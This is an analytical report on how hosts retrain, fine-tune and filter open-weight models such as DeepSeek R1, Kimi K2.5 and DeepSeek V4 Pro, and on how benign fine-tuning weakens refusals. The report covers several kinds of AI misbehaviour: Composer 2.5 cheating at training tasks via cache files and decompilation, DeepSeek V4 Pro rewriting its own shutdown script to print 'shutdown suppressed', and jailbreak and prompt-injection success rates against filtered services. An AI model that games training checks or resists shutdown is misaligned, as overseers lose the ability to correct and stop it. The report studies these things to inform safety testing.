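But R1 itself had the faults that Microsoft was trying to remove. It answered only about 30% of the questions in Microsoft's test of blocked topics, and complied with 44% of the harmful requests in another Microsoft test. If Microsoft had trained on R1's usual output, much of the data would have demonstrated those faults.

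Training a model on a random sample of its own answers has no effect on average, at least at the start. Each answer appears in the training data as often as the model already produces it, so the updates to each weight cancel out. If *p*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y*, the average update is proportional to the sum over all answers of *p*(*y*) × ∇log *p*(*y*). This equals the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

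Any systematic change must therefore come from how the engineers obtain or select the answers. They might ask the same question several times and keep only the good replies. If R1 had a 30.7% chance of answering each blocked question, ten tries would produce at least one answer about 97% of the time. But 30.7% is an average, and repeated tries would not help with a question that R1 always refuses. Engineers could instead add the missing facts, or an instruction to speak frankly, to R1's prompt and then delete the addition before training. Microsoft does not say which method it used.

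Flaws that the selection doesn't check for can survive retraining. Suppose R1 answers a question about Taiwan at length but adopts Beijing's account of the island's history. A check that R1 answered the question would accept that reply, and training on it would reinforce the slant. A wrong date or a poor coding practice would likewise pass a check for political slant. Microsoft warns that MAI-DS-R1 may retain biases from the original R1, particularly on cultural and demographic subjects.

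### What changed, and what did not

Microsoft tested the original R1, Perplexity's version and its own. These are the main results from its model card, converted to percentages where possible.

| Test | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked topics answered (about 3,300 prompts) | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Relevance of those answers (0–4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Harmful content in the answer (320 requests) | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
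| Harmful content in the reasoning trace (320 requests) | 39.4% | 32.5% | 13.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.7% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| School mathematics in Chinese (MGSM) | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Code completion (LiveCodeBench) | 26.0% | 20.0% | 54.0% |

The clearest change was on the blocked topics, where both retrained models answered nearly every prompt. Their answer rates differed by 0.2 percentage points, or only about seven prompts. Microsoft's answers scored higher for relevance, but on Microsoft's own internal scale. That scale measures whether an answer addresses the question, so a slanted or wrong answer could still score well.

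Perplexity had also tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. According to Perplexity's *R1 1776*, human annotators and AI judges looked for evasive or overly sanitised answers. Microsoft's test is a useful outside check because a competitor chose the questions, and R1 1776 still did well.

The test also covered 11 languages, so its results limit how much censorship could remain in any one of them. R1 1776 failed on about 30 prompts. If each language had an equal share of the test, about 300 prompts, and all the failures were in one language, the failure rate in that language would be about 10%. The same calculation gives about 8% for MAI-DS-R1. Microsoft published no scores by language, and the test doesn't show how the models behave in other languages.

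The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of requests for things like malicious code, disinformation and copyrighted text. Microsoft's retraining cut the share that succeeded by more than half. With Perplexity's R1 1776, about 13 more of the 320 requests succeeded than with the original model, which could be chance. The difference between the two retrained models makes sense because Perplexity set out to remove censorship, while Microsoft also trained on 110,000 safety examples. Removing political refusals doesn't necessarily make a model better or worse at refusing dangerous requests.

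The overall improvement looks less impressive when broken down by subject, because about half of it came from requests for copyrighted material. Microsoft's percentages imply that R1 complied with about 141 of the 320 requests and MAI-DS-R1 with about 67, a drop of 74. Copyright requests account for about 39 of that drop. Without the 80 copyright requests, the compliance rate fell from about 34% to 19%.

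Retraining helped much more with some of the remaining subjects than with others. MAI-DS-R1 complied with only 1.9% of the requests about illegal activities, down from 18.9%. For chemical and biological threats, the rate fell from 35.7% to 14.3%. For cybercrime, the model still complied with 38.5% of the requests, down from 51.9%. Those percentages suggest a drop from 27 to 20 requests out of 52, a difference small enough that it could be chance.

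Harmful material also remained in 13.4% of the reasoning traces, so a host that displays them would need to filter them separately. The comparison with R1 1776 is less reliable for traces, because Microsoft recorded 67 parse errors (outputs its software could not read properly) for R1 1776 and none for its own model. Microsoft does not explain how it counted these errors.

Most of the ability scores barely changed. The main loss was R1 1776's drop of more than eight points in Chinese mathematics, which a company testing only in English would have missed. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* compares R1 1776 with R1 on four benchmarks (MMLU, DROP, MATH-500 and AIME 2024), none of which tests mathematics in Chinese.

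MAI-DS-R1's score on code completion more than doubled, but it is hard to attribute this to better programming. Microsoft describes no coding examples in the training data, and the model did slightly worse than R1 on another code-writing test in the same family. The training may have changed how the model formats its code, or how soon it finishes reasoning, which matters because some tests cut off long answers. Part of the gain would then come from how the test works. A lower score could mislead for the same reason, so engineers should read the outputs before concluding that retraining has damaged or improved an ability.

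### Attacks and unknown faults

The retraining worked best on a fault that engineers could identify and test for. They knew that R1 avoided certain subjects, could write thousands of questions about them, and could easily recognise a refusal. Attacks are harder to deal with because the attacker chooses the wording, and unknown faults are harder because engineers don't know which questions would reveal them.

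Microsoft calls its measure for harmful requests the attack success rate but does not describe any jailbreak, so the 20.9% figure appears to show how often the model complied with the HarmBench requests as written. It is weak evidence of how well the model would resist someone trying to get around its refusals. In tests by Struppek and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request but complied with nearly every jailbroken one. MAI-DS-R1 started out weaker, complying with about a fifth of the requests even without a jailbreak.

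Microsoft reports no tests of agent hijacking, insecure code or triggers. Its coding tests measure whether a program gives the right result, so a program with a security hole can pass them. These results also don't show whether retraining removes a hidden trigger.

Microsoft also does not report how often MAI-DS-R1 refuses legitimate requests that sound dangerous, such as a nurse asking about the lethal dose of a drug. The blocked-topic test measures such refusals only for politically sensitive subjects. Training on 110,000 safety examples could plausibly make a model too cautious on other subjects, and a hospital would need to check for that.

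It is also unclear how well the new behaviour survives quantisation, which rounds the model's weights. Fine-tuning often changes individual weights only slightly, and rounding can erase those changes. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, for example, a change from 0.42 to 0.43 is lost because both become 0.4. Other small changes push a weight across a rounding boundary and move it a whole step, so part of the training survives. Microsoft (2025) also released an 8-bit version of MAI-DS-R1, but the model card has no separate results for it. A host would have to repeat the tests of blocked topics and harmful requests on the exact copy it serves.

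Microsoft warns that MAI-DS-R1 may be vulnerable to adversarial prompts and may produce harmful or biased content, and it tells developers to add content moderation and usage monitoring. On the Hugging Face model card, Microsoft adds that R1's previous limitations remain, "including security considerations". When Microsoft serves the model on Azure, it applies its own filters by default. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the retrained model without those filters, and further training can weaken the refusals that Microsoft added.

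Microsoft also says the model is not intended for medical advice, legal advice, or high-stakes decisions about money or safety. A hospital that used MAI-DS-R1 to answer clinical questions would therefore be going against the advice of the company that retrained it. Removing the censorship also gives operators more to do, because Microsoft warns that the model's political answers could conflict with local laws and says operators must ensure they comply.

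After the hearing, Rosen asked Smith in writing whether people could safely use AI models from adversarial nations. In his reply, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee record, Smith encouraged customers to read the documentation, adopt safeguards such as content filters and run safety evaluations for their own use. That is considerably more work for customers than his spoken answer about removing harmful side effects suggested.

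### What hosts did with newer models

DeepSeek released an updated model, R1-0528, on 28 May 2025, six weeks after Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1. Microsoft's retraining of the original R1 did not change the new model's weights. Microsoft could reuse its prompts on the new version, but it would have to train and test again.

Azure began offering R1-0528 nine days later. In *DeepSeek-R1-0528 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*, Moneypenny (2025) presented it as DeepSeek's latest release and said Microsoft had seen fourfold growth in deployments compared with the original R1 in less than 36 hours. Customers were moving quickly to a newer model than the one Microsoft had retrained. CAISI later found that R1-0528 had weak resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking, although it ran its own copy rather than Azure's.

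Nvidia added R1-0528 to its catalogue on 9 June, with a notice that it neither owned nor developed the model and a link to DeepSeek's model card (NVIDIA, 2025). Customers can learn from such a notice who made the weights, but they still have to find out what the host has tested and which filters it has added.

It is harder to tell how much the two retrained models are still used. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, still had its *R1 1776* page online in 2026, but the page doesn't prove that anyone serves the model. An undated copy of Hugging Face's page for MAI-DS-R1 shows 284 downloads in a month and no outside host offering the model. Anyone who kept the weights of either model can still run them, though both models are now far behind the best open ones.

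By 2026 Microsoft was working on another retrained DeepSeek model. Axios' *Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork* (2026) reported in June that the company was considering DeepSeek V4, or another open model, as a cheaper option for Copilot Cowork, its AI agent for office work. Some customers were running hundreds of tasks a week on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which made unlimited use too expensive to offer. Microsoft told Axios that it had fine-tuned V4 and added safeguards, including changes to reduce bias. It would host the model on Azure and let customers choose whether to use it. Microsoft had not made a final choice, and the report includes no results comparing V4 before and after the changes.

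A host arguably has more reason to retrain a model for a product like Copilot Cowork than for a catalogue of over a thousand models, because it sells the product under its own name and knows roughly what the model will do there. But an office agent reads emails and documents and acts on them, so agent hijacking becomes a central risk. The published tests of MAI-DS-R1 did not cover hijacking, and reducing political bias would not lower that risk.

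Microsoft has also begun to build its own reasoning models, and unveiled MAI-Thinking-1 on 2 June 2026. *Tip*, a personal blog post by valerasnarbutas, describes the model as trained from scratch on commercially licensed data, without learning from another model's outputs. Training this way avoids inheriting DeepSeek's faults, but the model can have faults of its own, and few hosts or hospitals could afford to train one.

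## Cursor fine-tunes Kimi K2.5 for a commercial product

Microsoft and Perplexity retrained R1 to change which questions it would answer. More often, a company fine-tunes a model to make it better at a particular job, using examples unrelated to safety. Such training can still weaken the model's refusals, and the company won't notice unless it tests for that. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, is a useful example because it has published much of what it did. Its Composer 2 model, released in March 2026, was built from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

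### What Cursor trained

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team chose a base model. The team compared Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 on knowledge of programming facts, keeping track of a file through many edits, and predicting Cursor's private code. DeepSeek did best on the last two, while Kimi led on programming facts with 83.2% to DeepSeek's 68.9%. Cursor chose Kimi for its general strength and its efficiency on Cursor's systems. None of the criteria in the report concerns safety.

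Training had two stages. In the first, called continued pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token in a large body of text, mostly code, and then had a short round of supervised training on coding tasks. The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model attempted each task several times in a simulated Cursor session, software scored the attempts, and training made the better ones more likely. Cursor rewarded correct and concise code, good style and clear communication, and penalised habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

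In simplified form, for a task *x* and attempts *y*₁ to *y*ₙ with rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₙ that average *r̄*, the change in the weights θ is proportional to

the sum, from *i* = 1 to *n*, of (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) × ∇log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*; θ)

Attempts that score above average become more likely and those below average become less likely. Suppose the model solves a task in seven of eight attempts and refuses in the eighth. If a solution scores 1 and a refusal scores 0, the average is 0.875, so the refusal gets a multiplier of −0.875 and training makes refusal less likely. This happens whenever the task set includes something the model sometimes refuses, even if nobody intends it.

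Ordinary coding tasks can look dangerous to safety filters. When Cursor ran OpenAI's models on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line tasks, OpenAI's filters refused five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3 Codex, and Cursor scored each refusal as zero. That scoring is fair for measuring usefulness, but using it in training would teach a model not to refuse. Cursor doesn't report whether Kimi refused any of its training tasks.

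Cursor's training raised the score on its private benchmark, which uses real requests from its engineers, from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2. The Terminal-Bench score rose from 47.3 to 61.7.

Cursor's training was also unusually extensive for fine-tuning. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor's Lee Robinson put the base model's share of the total computing at about a quarter, which means Cursor used roughly three times as much computing as Moonshot had. For the later Composer 2.5, which starts from the same Kimi weights, Cursor puts its own share at 85%, or nearly six times Moonshot's. Retraining on that scale may also bring legal duties in Europe. The computing figures don't show how much of Kimi's original behaviour survived.

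### How the origin became public

Cursor's launch announcement said that Composer 2 came from further training of a base model, but didn't name that model. Within hours, an outside developer examining traffic to Cursor's servers found an internal label that pointed to Kimi K2.5, and Cursor then confirmed that this was the base. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through the host Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership". Rush's summary for Cursor in *A technical report on Composer 2* also names Kimi K2.5 as the base and thanks its makers.

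The omission mattered for safety as well as courtesy, because a bank that uses Composer 2 can't look up test results for the original model, or react to news of a fault in it, unless it knows which model that was. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) published an investigation that included documents and briefings from Anysphere. They warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees recommend a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product.

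With such a list, the bank would know which tests to look for, but not whether those tests still apply after Cursor's training.

Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere in August, and the two companies are training a much larger model from scratch.

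### What Cursor tested

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives no results for harmful requests, jailbreaks or agent hijacking, either for Composer 2 or for Kimi K2.5 before Cursor's training. Besides checking whether the code ran, Cursor tested how the model handles ambiguous requests and interruptions, whether it follows instructions, whether it edits files when the user only asked a question, and how good its code and comments are. These tests make sense for a coding assistant, and a couple bear on safety, since an agent that edits files without being asked can do damage. None of them measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, such as a request to write ransomware.

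Cursor may have run other, unpublished tests, and it may have filters around the model. It also has less reason to care about refusals than a general chatbot company. For a programmer at a bank, a hijacked agent or a security hole in the generated code is probably a bigger danger than a colleague asking for malware. However, the published results don't cover hijacking, and the report doesn't give separate figures for security holes when it discusses code quality.

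Cursor's announcement of the next version, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, contains a more direct safety finding. Cursor writes that it used 25 times as many artificial training tasks as before, and that the model found increasingly sophisticated ways to cheat at them. In one type of task, Cursor deletes a feature from a program and the model has to rebuild it. The model once found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered a deleted function signature. In another case it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught these cases with AI agents that monitor the training.

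This is evidence that Cursor watches for unwanted behaviour and publishes some of what it finds. The cheating is also a reason to test beyond coding, because a model that learns bad behaviour in one narrow task can behave badly in others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. It advised harm, for example, or said that AI should rule over people. Cursor's case is milder because it was trying to stop the cheating rather than teach it, but training still rewards any cheating that the monitors miss.

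### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

A model uses many of the same weights for safety as for its other behaviour. For example, weights that help it write a polite summary also help it decide whether to refuse a request. Several researchers have looked for a set of directions in the weights that affects only safety. Ponkshe and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Distinct*, found that the directions that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour.

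A little calculus shows what follows from this. Let *s* be the lead that a refusal has over an answer when the model picks its first word, as in the earlier example about rounding. One training step of size η on a task with loss *L* changes that lead by approximately

Δ*s* ≈ −η ∇*L* · ∇*s*

The product on the right is zero only if the direction that improves the task is perpendicular to the direction that affects refusals, and there is no reason to expect them to be exactly perpendicular. Small changes in *s* can add up over thousands of training steps. If they reduce *s* from 5 to 1, the chance of refusing falls from 99.3% to 73.1%. An engineer who is training a model to write SQL normally measures only *L*. The model's SQL could improve while it refuses less often, and SQL tests would not reveal the change in refusals.

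Some harmless training examples weaken a model's safety more than others. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), He and colleagues showed in 2024 that ordinary examples weaken safety when they would change the weights in a similar way to harmful data. The formula predicts this. A company that screens its training data for offensive text won't catch these examples, because they contain none.

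The second part of the explanation is that ordinary training affects the first few words of an answer. Nearly every target answer in an ordinary training set starts by helping. When the user asks for a summary, for example, the answer begins with the summary. Training on thousands of these examples makes a helpful opening more likely for all kinds of requests. Once a model has begun to comply, it tends to continue, because it learned from text in which the second half of a sentence fits the first.

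*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) tested how much a model's safety depends on the first few words of its answers. A version of Meta's Llama 2 with no safety training produced harmful answers to about 69% of harmful requests. When its answers were forced to begin with "I cannot fulfill", the rate fell to about 5%, and the model behaved almost like a safe one. The paper also found that safety training had changed Llama 2's predictions mostly at the start of its answers, so little protection remains if later training changes the start again.

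*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning suppressed refusals in models that take spoken input, but the models still detected harmful requests internally. If that holds for text models, repair should be easier, because retraining would only have to reconnect detection to refusal.

### How much safety is lost, and how much comes back

Qi and colleagues drew attention to the problem in an earlier paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, and then sent them 330 harmful requests. The share of requests that produced clearly harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Keeping GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights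 secret did not prevent this, because customers could fine-tune the model through OpenAI's service.

How much safety a model loses depends on what it is fine-tuned on. Qi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on three narrower tasks, starting from a harmful-answer rate of 1.5%. The rate rose to about 23% after training on conversation summaries, about 15% after database queries, and only about 3% after school mathematics. Companies often fine-tune models for medicine, finance and law, and Cisco's *State of AI Security* (2025) described tests of Llama 2 models adapted to those fields. They were about three times as likely as the original to follow jailbreak instructions and 22 times as likely to produce harmful output. The second ratio may sound worse than it is, because the original model rarely produced harmful output.

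Safety losses are larger when researchers deliberately pick the most damaging examples. In the audio study, fine-tuning on harmless recordings selected for their closeness to harmful material raised the success rate of jailbreaks from single digits to as much as 87.12%. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which 100 harmless examples were enough to damage safety severely. A hospital that fine-tunes on its discharge letters isn't selecting for harm, so it should expect results closer to those from unselected data.

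Engineers have three main remedies.

The simplest method is to mix refusals into the training data, so that the model doesn't begin by complying in every example. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) found that a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, made a model substantially safer without noticeably reducing its abilities. When they added too many, the model began to refuse harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

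Another remedy is to limit how much training can change the model. Qi and colleagues penalised changes to the first few words of answers. With the penalty, the harmful-answer rate was about 3% after training on summaries or database queries, compared with 23% and 15% respectively without it. The model learned the new tasks almost as well. Choosing ordinary training settings more carefully also helps. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that better step sizes, batch sizes and similar settings cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% on Llama models, with no loss of usefulness. Some of the damage in earlier experiments therefore came from poorly chosen settings.

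Cursor's reinforcement learning included a limit of this general kind, a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of a reference copy. But such a penalty is calculated on the prompts used in training, and Cursor's were coding tasks. The penalty could keep the model's coding style fairly steady while the model's response to a request for help making nerve gas drifted.

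The third option is to repair the model after fine-tuning. Bhardwaj and colleagues (2024) subtracted the weights of a deliberately unsafe model from those of a safe one and added the difference to the fine-tuned model. In tests that included code, mathematics and several languages, this reduced the share of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% after light fine-tuning and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning. A company can also retune the model for safety by conventional means, as Microsoft did with R1.

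None of these experiments tested a model like Composer 2. Most gave a short round of training to versions of Llama with 7 or 8 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion, and Cursor used more computing power to train it further than Moonshot had used to train it originally. Newer models' refusals may be harder to weaken, but heavier training has more opportunity to weaken them. The studies are good evidence that Cursor should check whether Composer 2 still refuses harmful requests, but they are a poor guide to what it would find.

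### What the upstream developer can build in

The company doing the fine-tuning is responsible for all these remedies. The upstream developer could reduce that work by releasing weights that stay safe when trained further.

One way is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less to reveal when its refusals fail. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text relevant to biological weapons. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of that subject without hurting their performance on other subjects. When the researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, the protection withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier methods had.

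Those attacks were deliberate. A company that fine-tunes for office work or programming has no reason to train on virology, so filtering should protect it better than the attack results suggest. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, and an assistant with web search can find such information by itself. Filtering also suits virology better than hacking. Few of Cursor's customers need to know how to enhance a virus, but programmers need to know how attackers exploit memory errors in order to fix them. Filtering out everything useful for hacking would therefore make a coding model worse. Filtering also doesn't prevent hijacking, which depends on the model following an attacker's instructions rather than on dangerous knowledge.

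Tamper-resistant training leaves the knowledge in the training data and tries to make the safeguards hard to remove. During training, the developer simulates attempts to fine-tune the safeguards away and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi and colleagues re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. Safeguards trained against simulated attacks may resist only those attacks. They might still survive fine-tuning by an honest company that isn't trying to remove them, but a developer would need to test that separately.

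Recent flagship models don't seem to have solved the problem. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees cite an assessment in which testers cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

Modular training is the newest of these approaches. The developer directs what the model learns about a dangerous subject into designated weights, then deletes them before release. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia and let biology articles update only the designated weights. The method worked better than data filtering when some articles were mislabeled, which matters because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly. Recovering the deleted knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did with a method that tries to make a finished model forget. A developer could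 also keep the complete model for approved laboratories and publish only the reduced one. But the models were small and the subject was clearly bounded, and it is unclear whether the method works for a trillion-parameter model or for a skill as hard to separate from ordinary work as hacking.

### Retesting after each update

The formula for Δ*s* also shows why a company can't carry a safety result over from one version of a model to the next. The change in refusals depends on how the new training interacts with all the existing weights, so the size of the update alone doesn't determine it. Training on school mathematics and training on database queries both looked harmless, but one did about seven times as much damage as the other. In practice, a safety result holds only for the exact weights tested, so a test of Kimi K2.5 gives no more than a reasonable first guess about Composer 2.

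To apply that rule, an engineer first has to know which weights those are. The engineer can compute a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short string that changes if even one weight does, and store it with the test results. If the hash of the file on the servers doesn't match, the tests were run on a different model.

The engineer then runs the same tests on the old and new versions with the same settings. For Cursor, these would include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, files with hidden instructions, and legitimate security work that the model should help with. The tests have to use the copy that customers will get, including its system prompt, tools and numerical precision. Cursor already ran the largest layers in a 4-bit format during reinforcement learning so that the model in training would match the one generating answers.

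Small losses take many prompts to detect. If an update raises the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 3%, a company needs roughly 770 prompts per version for an 80% chance of seeing a statistically significant difference. A hundred would be enough to detect a loss as large as the one in the Alpaca experiment. Automated graders make either number practical, though a person should read a sample of the answers. Testers also need to try new jailbreaks alongside a fixed list, because the update may have created a weakness that the old list doesn't cover.

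Cursor has most of what it needs to test its models for safety. For each checkpoint it tests, its system reserves a server, loads the new weights and runs the model inside a fixed copy of the real product. Adding a set of harmful requests to that process would cost little compared with the training. Cursor has published results for Composer 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Each would need its own safety results, even 2.5, which shares a base model with Composer 2 but was trained differently afterwards.

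A customer such as a bank is in a harder position because it doesn't hold the weights, can't compute their hash and may not know when they change. It can require Cursor by contract to name the base model, announce updates in advance, give each version an identifier and supply test results for each one. It can also run its own few hundred test prompts whenever the identifier changes, and ask to stay on the old version until the new one passes.

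## DeepSeek with and without a host's filters

Microsoft's retraining of R1 did not carry over to the next version of the model. A filter is separate from the model's weights, so a host can keep using it when the model changes and can update it without changing the model. Testers have measured how much filters help by running DeepSeek models with and without them.

### One request through a filtered service

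Suppose a hospital builds a staff assistant on a DeepSeek model rented from a cloud host, and a nurse asks it for the highest safe dose of morphine for a frail patient. The hospital's software adds a system prompt to the question, perhaps with a page from the hospital's drug handbook, and sends everything to the host.

The host checks the input first. One or more classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories, score it for content such as violence or self-harm. If a score exceeds the threshold for its category, the host blocks the request and the DeepSeek model never runs. A stricter threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones, such as a nurse's question about morphine.

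If the request passes, the model answers or refuses. Classifiers then check the answer, usually together with the question, because an answer like "up to 200 of them" is harmless if the question was about paper clips but dangerous if it was about tablets.

Depending on the settings, the service can then deliver the answer, replace it with a standard message, mask part of it (a patient's name, for example), or deliver it and record a warning for someone to read later.

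Each check adds delay. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, write the total waiting time as

*L* = *T*(input check) + *T*(model) + *T*(output check) + 2 × *T*(network)

where the last term covers sending text to a filter that runs elsewhere. They cite measurements of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models. More than a second is noticeable in a chat, and an agent that makes hundreds of calls would pay it each time, so hosts have a reason to prefer small, fast filters even if larger ones are more accurate.

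### Azure filters by default, Amazon Bedrock on request

Microsoft's Azure runs both the prompt and the answer through classifiers. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, this applies to every model that Azure sells directly, apart from audio models. A customer who rents another developer's model this way therefore starts with filters on.

The core classifiers cover violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. Each grades the text as safe, low, medium or high, and Microsoft sets the default threshold at medium. Microsoft also offers optional classifiers for jailbreaks, for known text such as song lyrics, and for code copied from public repositories. "Optional" seems to mean that customers can turn them off, since Microsoft says its default settings address protected material and attacks in the user's prompt.

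The four core categories are violence, hate, sex and self-harm, which don't cover malware or hacking. A polite request for a computer virus contains none of the four, so those classifiers are unlikely to give it a high score.

The filters also don't check facts. The closest thing Azure offers is a groundedness check, which tests whether an answer agrees with documents the customer supplied. It could catch a morphine dose that contradicts the hospital's handbook, but only if the right page is among those documents. In documentation from March 2025, Microsoft listed this check as a preview feature that was off by default.

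Customers attach a filter configuration to each copy of a model they run. How far they can loosen it depends on the model. For OpenAI's models, Microsoft lets only "managed customers" apply for full control, and it was not accepting new ones. When R1 launched, by contrast, customers could simply switch the filter off. A hospital that buys a DeepSeek product from a software firm should therefore ask the firm for its filter settings, even if the product runs on Azure.

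Amazon leaves more to the customer. Its Bedrock service applies a guardrail, which is a set of policies, only if the customer creates one and the customer's software names it when sending a request to the model. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a guardrail can include content filters, image filters, filters for sensitive information, forbidden topics and forbidden words.

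Bedrock's content filters cover more than Azure's four core categories. AWS lists hate speech, insults, sex, violence, misconduct (including criminal activity) and attacks on the prompt. For each category, the customer sets the filter strength to none, low, medium or high, and can choose different strengths for prompts and answers. According to AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*, the customer also chooses between "Block" and "Detect", which records the problem but lets the text through. Detect is useful for measuring false alarms before launch, but the filter won't stop anything if an administrator forgets to switch it to Block afterwards.

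A hospital that runs DeepSeek on its own servers could still use Bedrock's filters, because customers can send text to them without using a Bedrock model, but the text would then leave the hospital. AWS also warns that blocked content appears as plain text in the customer's invocation logs if those are turned on, and a blocked question may well contain a patient's details.

### PointGuard's test of R1 on Azure

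PointGuard AI, formerly AppSOC, tested the R1 model on Azure in 2025 with Microsoft's filters on and off. PointGuard AI sells AI security products, including the testing tool it used, so it benefits if buyers decide that a host's own filters aren't enough. Its *PointGuard Labs Report* gives the failure rates below. The last column divides the rate with filters by the rate without them, which estimates the share of the model's failures that got past the filters.

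| Test | Failures without filters | Failures with filters | Share of failures remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 37.6% | 5% | 13% |
| Toxic content | 14.8% | 4% | 27% |
| Leaks of training data | 32.7% | 10% | 31% |
| Prompt injection | 57.1% | 40% | 70% |
| Malware | 96.7% | 93.8% | 97% |
| Virus code | 93.3% | 93.3% | 100% |

Prompt injection is text that tries to override the operator's instructions, and agent hijacking is one form of it. PointGuard's summary lists that pair of figures in the opposite order from the rest, but a longer PointGuard AI article treats 40% as the rate with filters on.

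The filters helped most with problems that Azure's classifiers cover. Azure has a classifier for jailbreaks, and its hate and violence categories overlap with toxic content. The filters made almost no difference to malicious code, which none of Azure's four core categories covers. A host could improve the results in the last two rows by adding a classifier for malicious code, but the host would then have to distinguish criminals from security teams.

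Even when filters cut the jailbreak success rate to 5%, a user who makes ten independent attempts has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 99% without filters.

PointGuard gives no sample sizes in its summary, so the three-point improvement on malware could be chance, as could the rise from 5.8% to 6.9% in a category it calls supply chain. PointGuard also reports that the filters eliminated hallucinations (invented facts), which is hard to explain because Azure's default classifiers don't check facts. PointGuard may have switched on the groundedness check, or the test may have been too small to show the remaining errors.

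PointGuard's overall risk score fell only from 8.4 out of 10 without filters to 8.3 with them. The overall score doesn't show buyers how much the filters' value depends on the risk they care about. The filters would help a school worried about abusive content a lot, but would do almost nothing for a software firm worried about malware.

R1 on Azure without filters failed about as often as copies that PointGuard had downloaded from DeepSeek and tested earlier, so any improvement had to come from the filters.

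### Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

PointGuard tested a model that is now old. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI for a newer and much larger assessment of its August 2026 model. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes the 84-page report, which covers 36 evaluations: 16 of dangerous abilities, 13 of the model's behaviour and willingness to assist with dangerous uses, and seven of resistance to attack. For comparison, Concordia also tested GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and the April version of DeepSeek's model.

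Concordia reached the model through an online interface and ran it with and without additional guardrails. Concordia does not say in its summary who made the guardrails, but Faisal (2026) identifies them as DeepSeek's own in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*.

One test gave the model a task in a work environment containing a script that would shut it down when the task was done. Without guardrails, the model rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40% of relevant cases. In one run, it made the script print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working. With guardrails, the rate was 12%. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported in October that a Chinese AI safety group found DeepSeek's latest model could disable shutdown software.

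The drop from 40% to 12% is large, but Concordia's public summary doesn't give the number of cases. With 25 cases in each condition, the counts would be 10 without guardrails and 3 with them, which is borderline evidence of a real difference. With 100 in each, the counts would be 40 and 12, which is clear evidence. Faisal also reports that 80% of the runs without guardrails contained signs that the model was aware of being tested.

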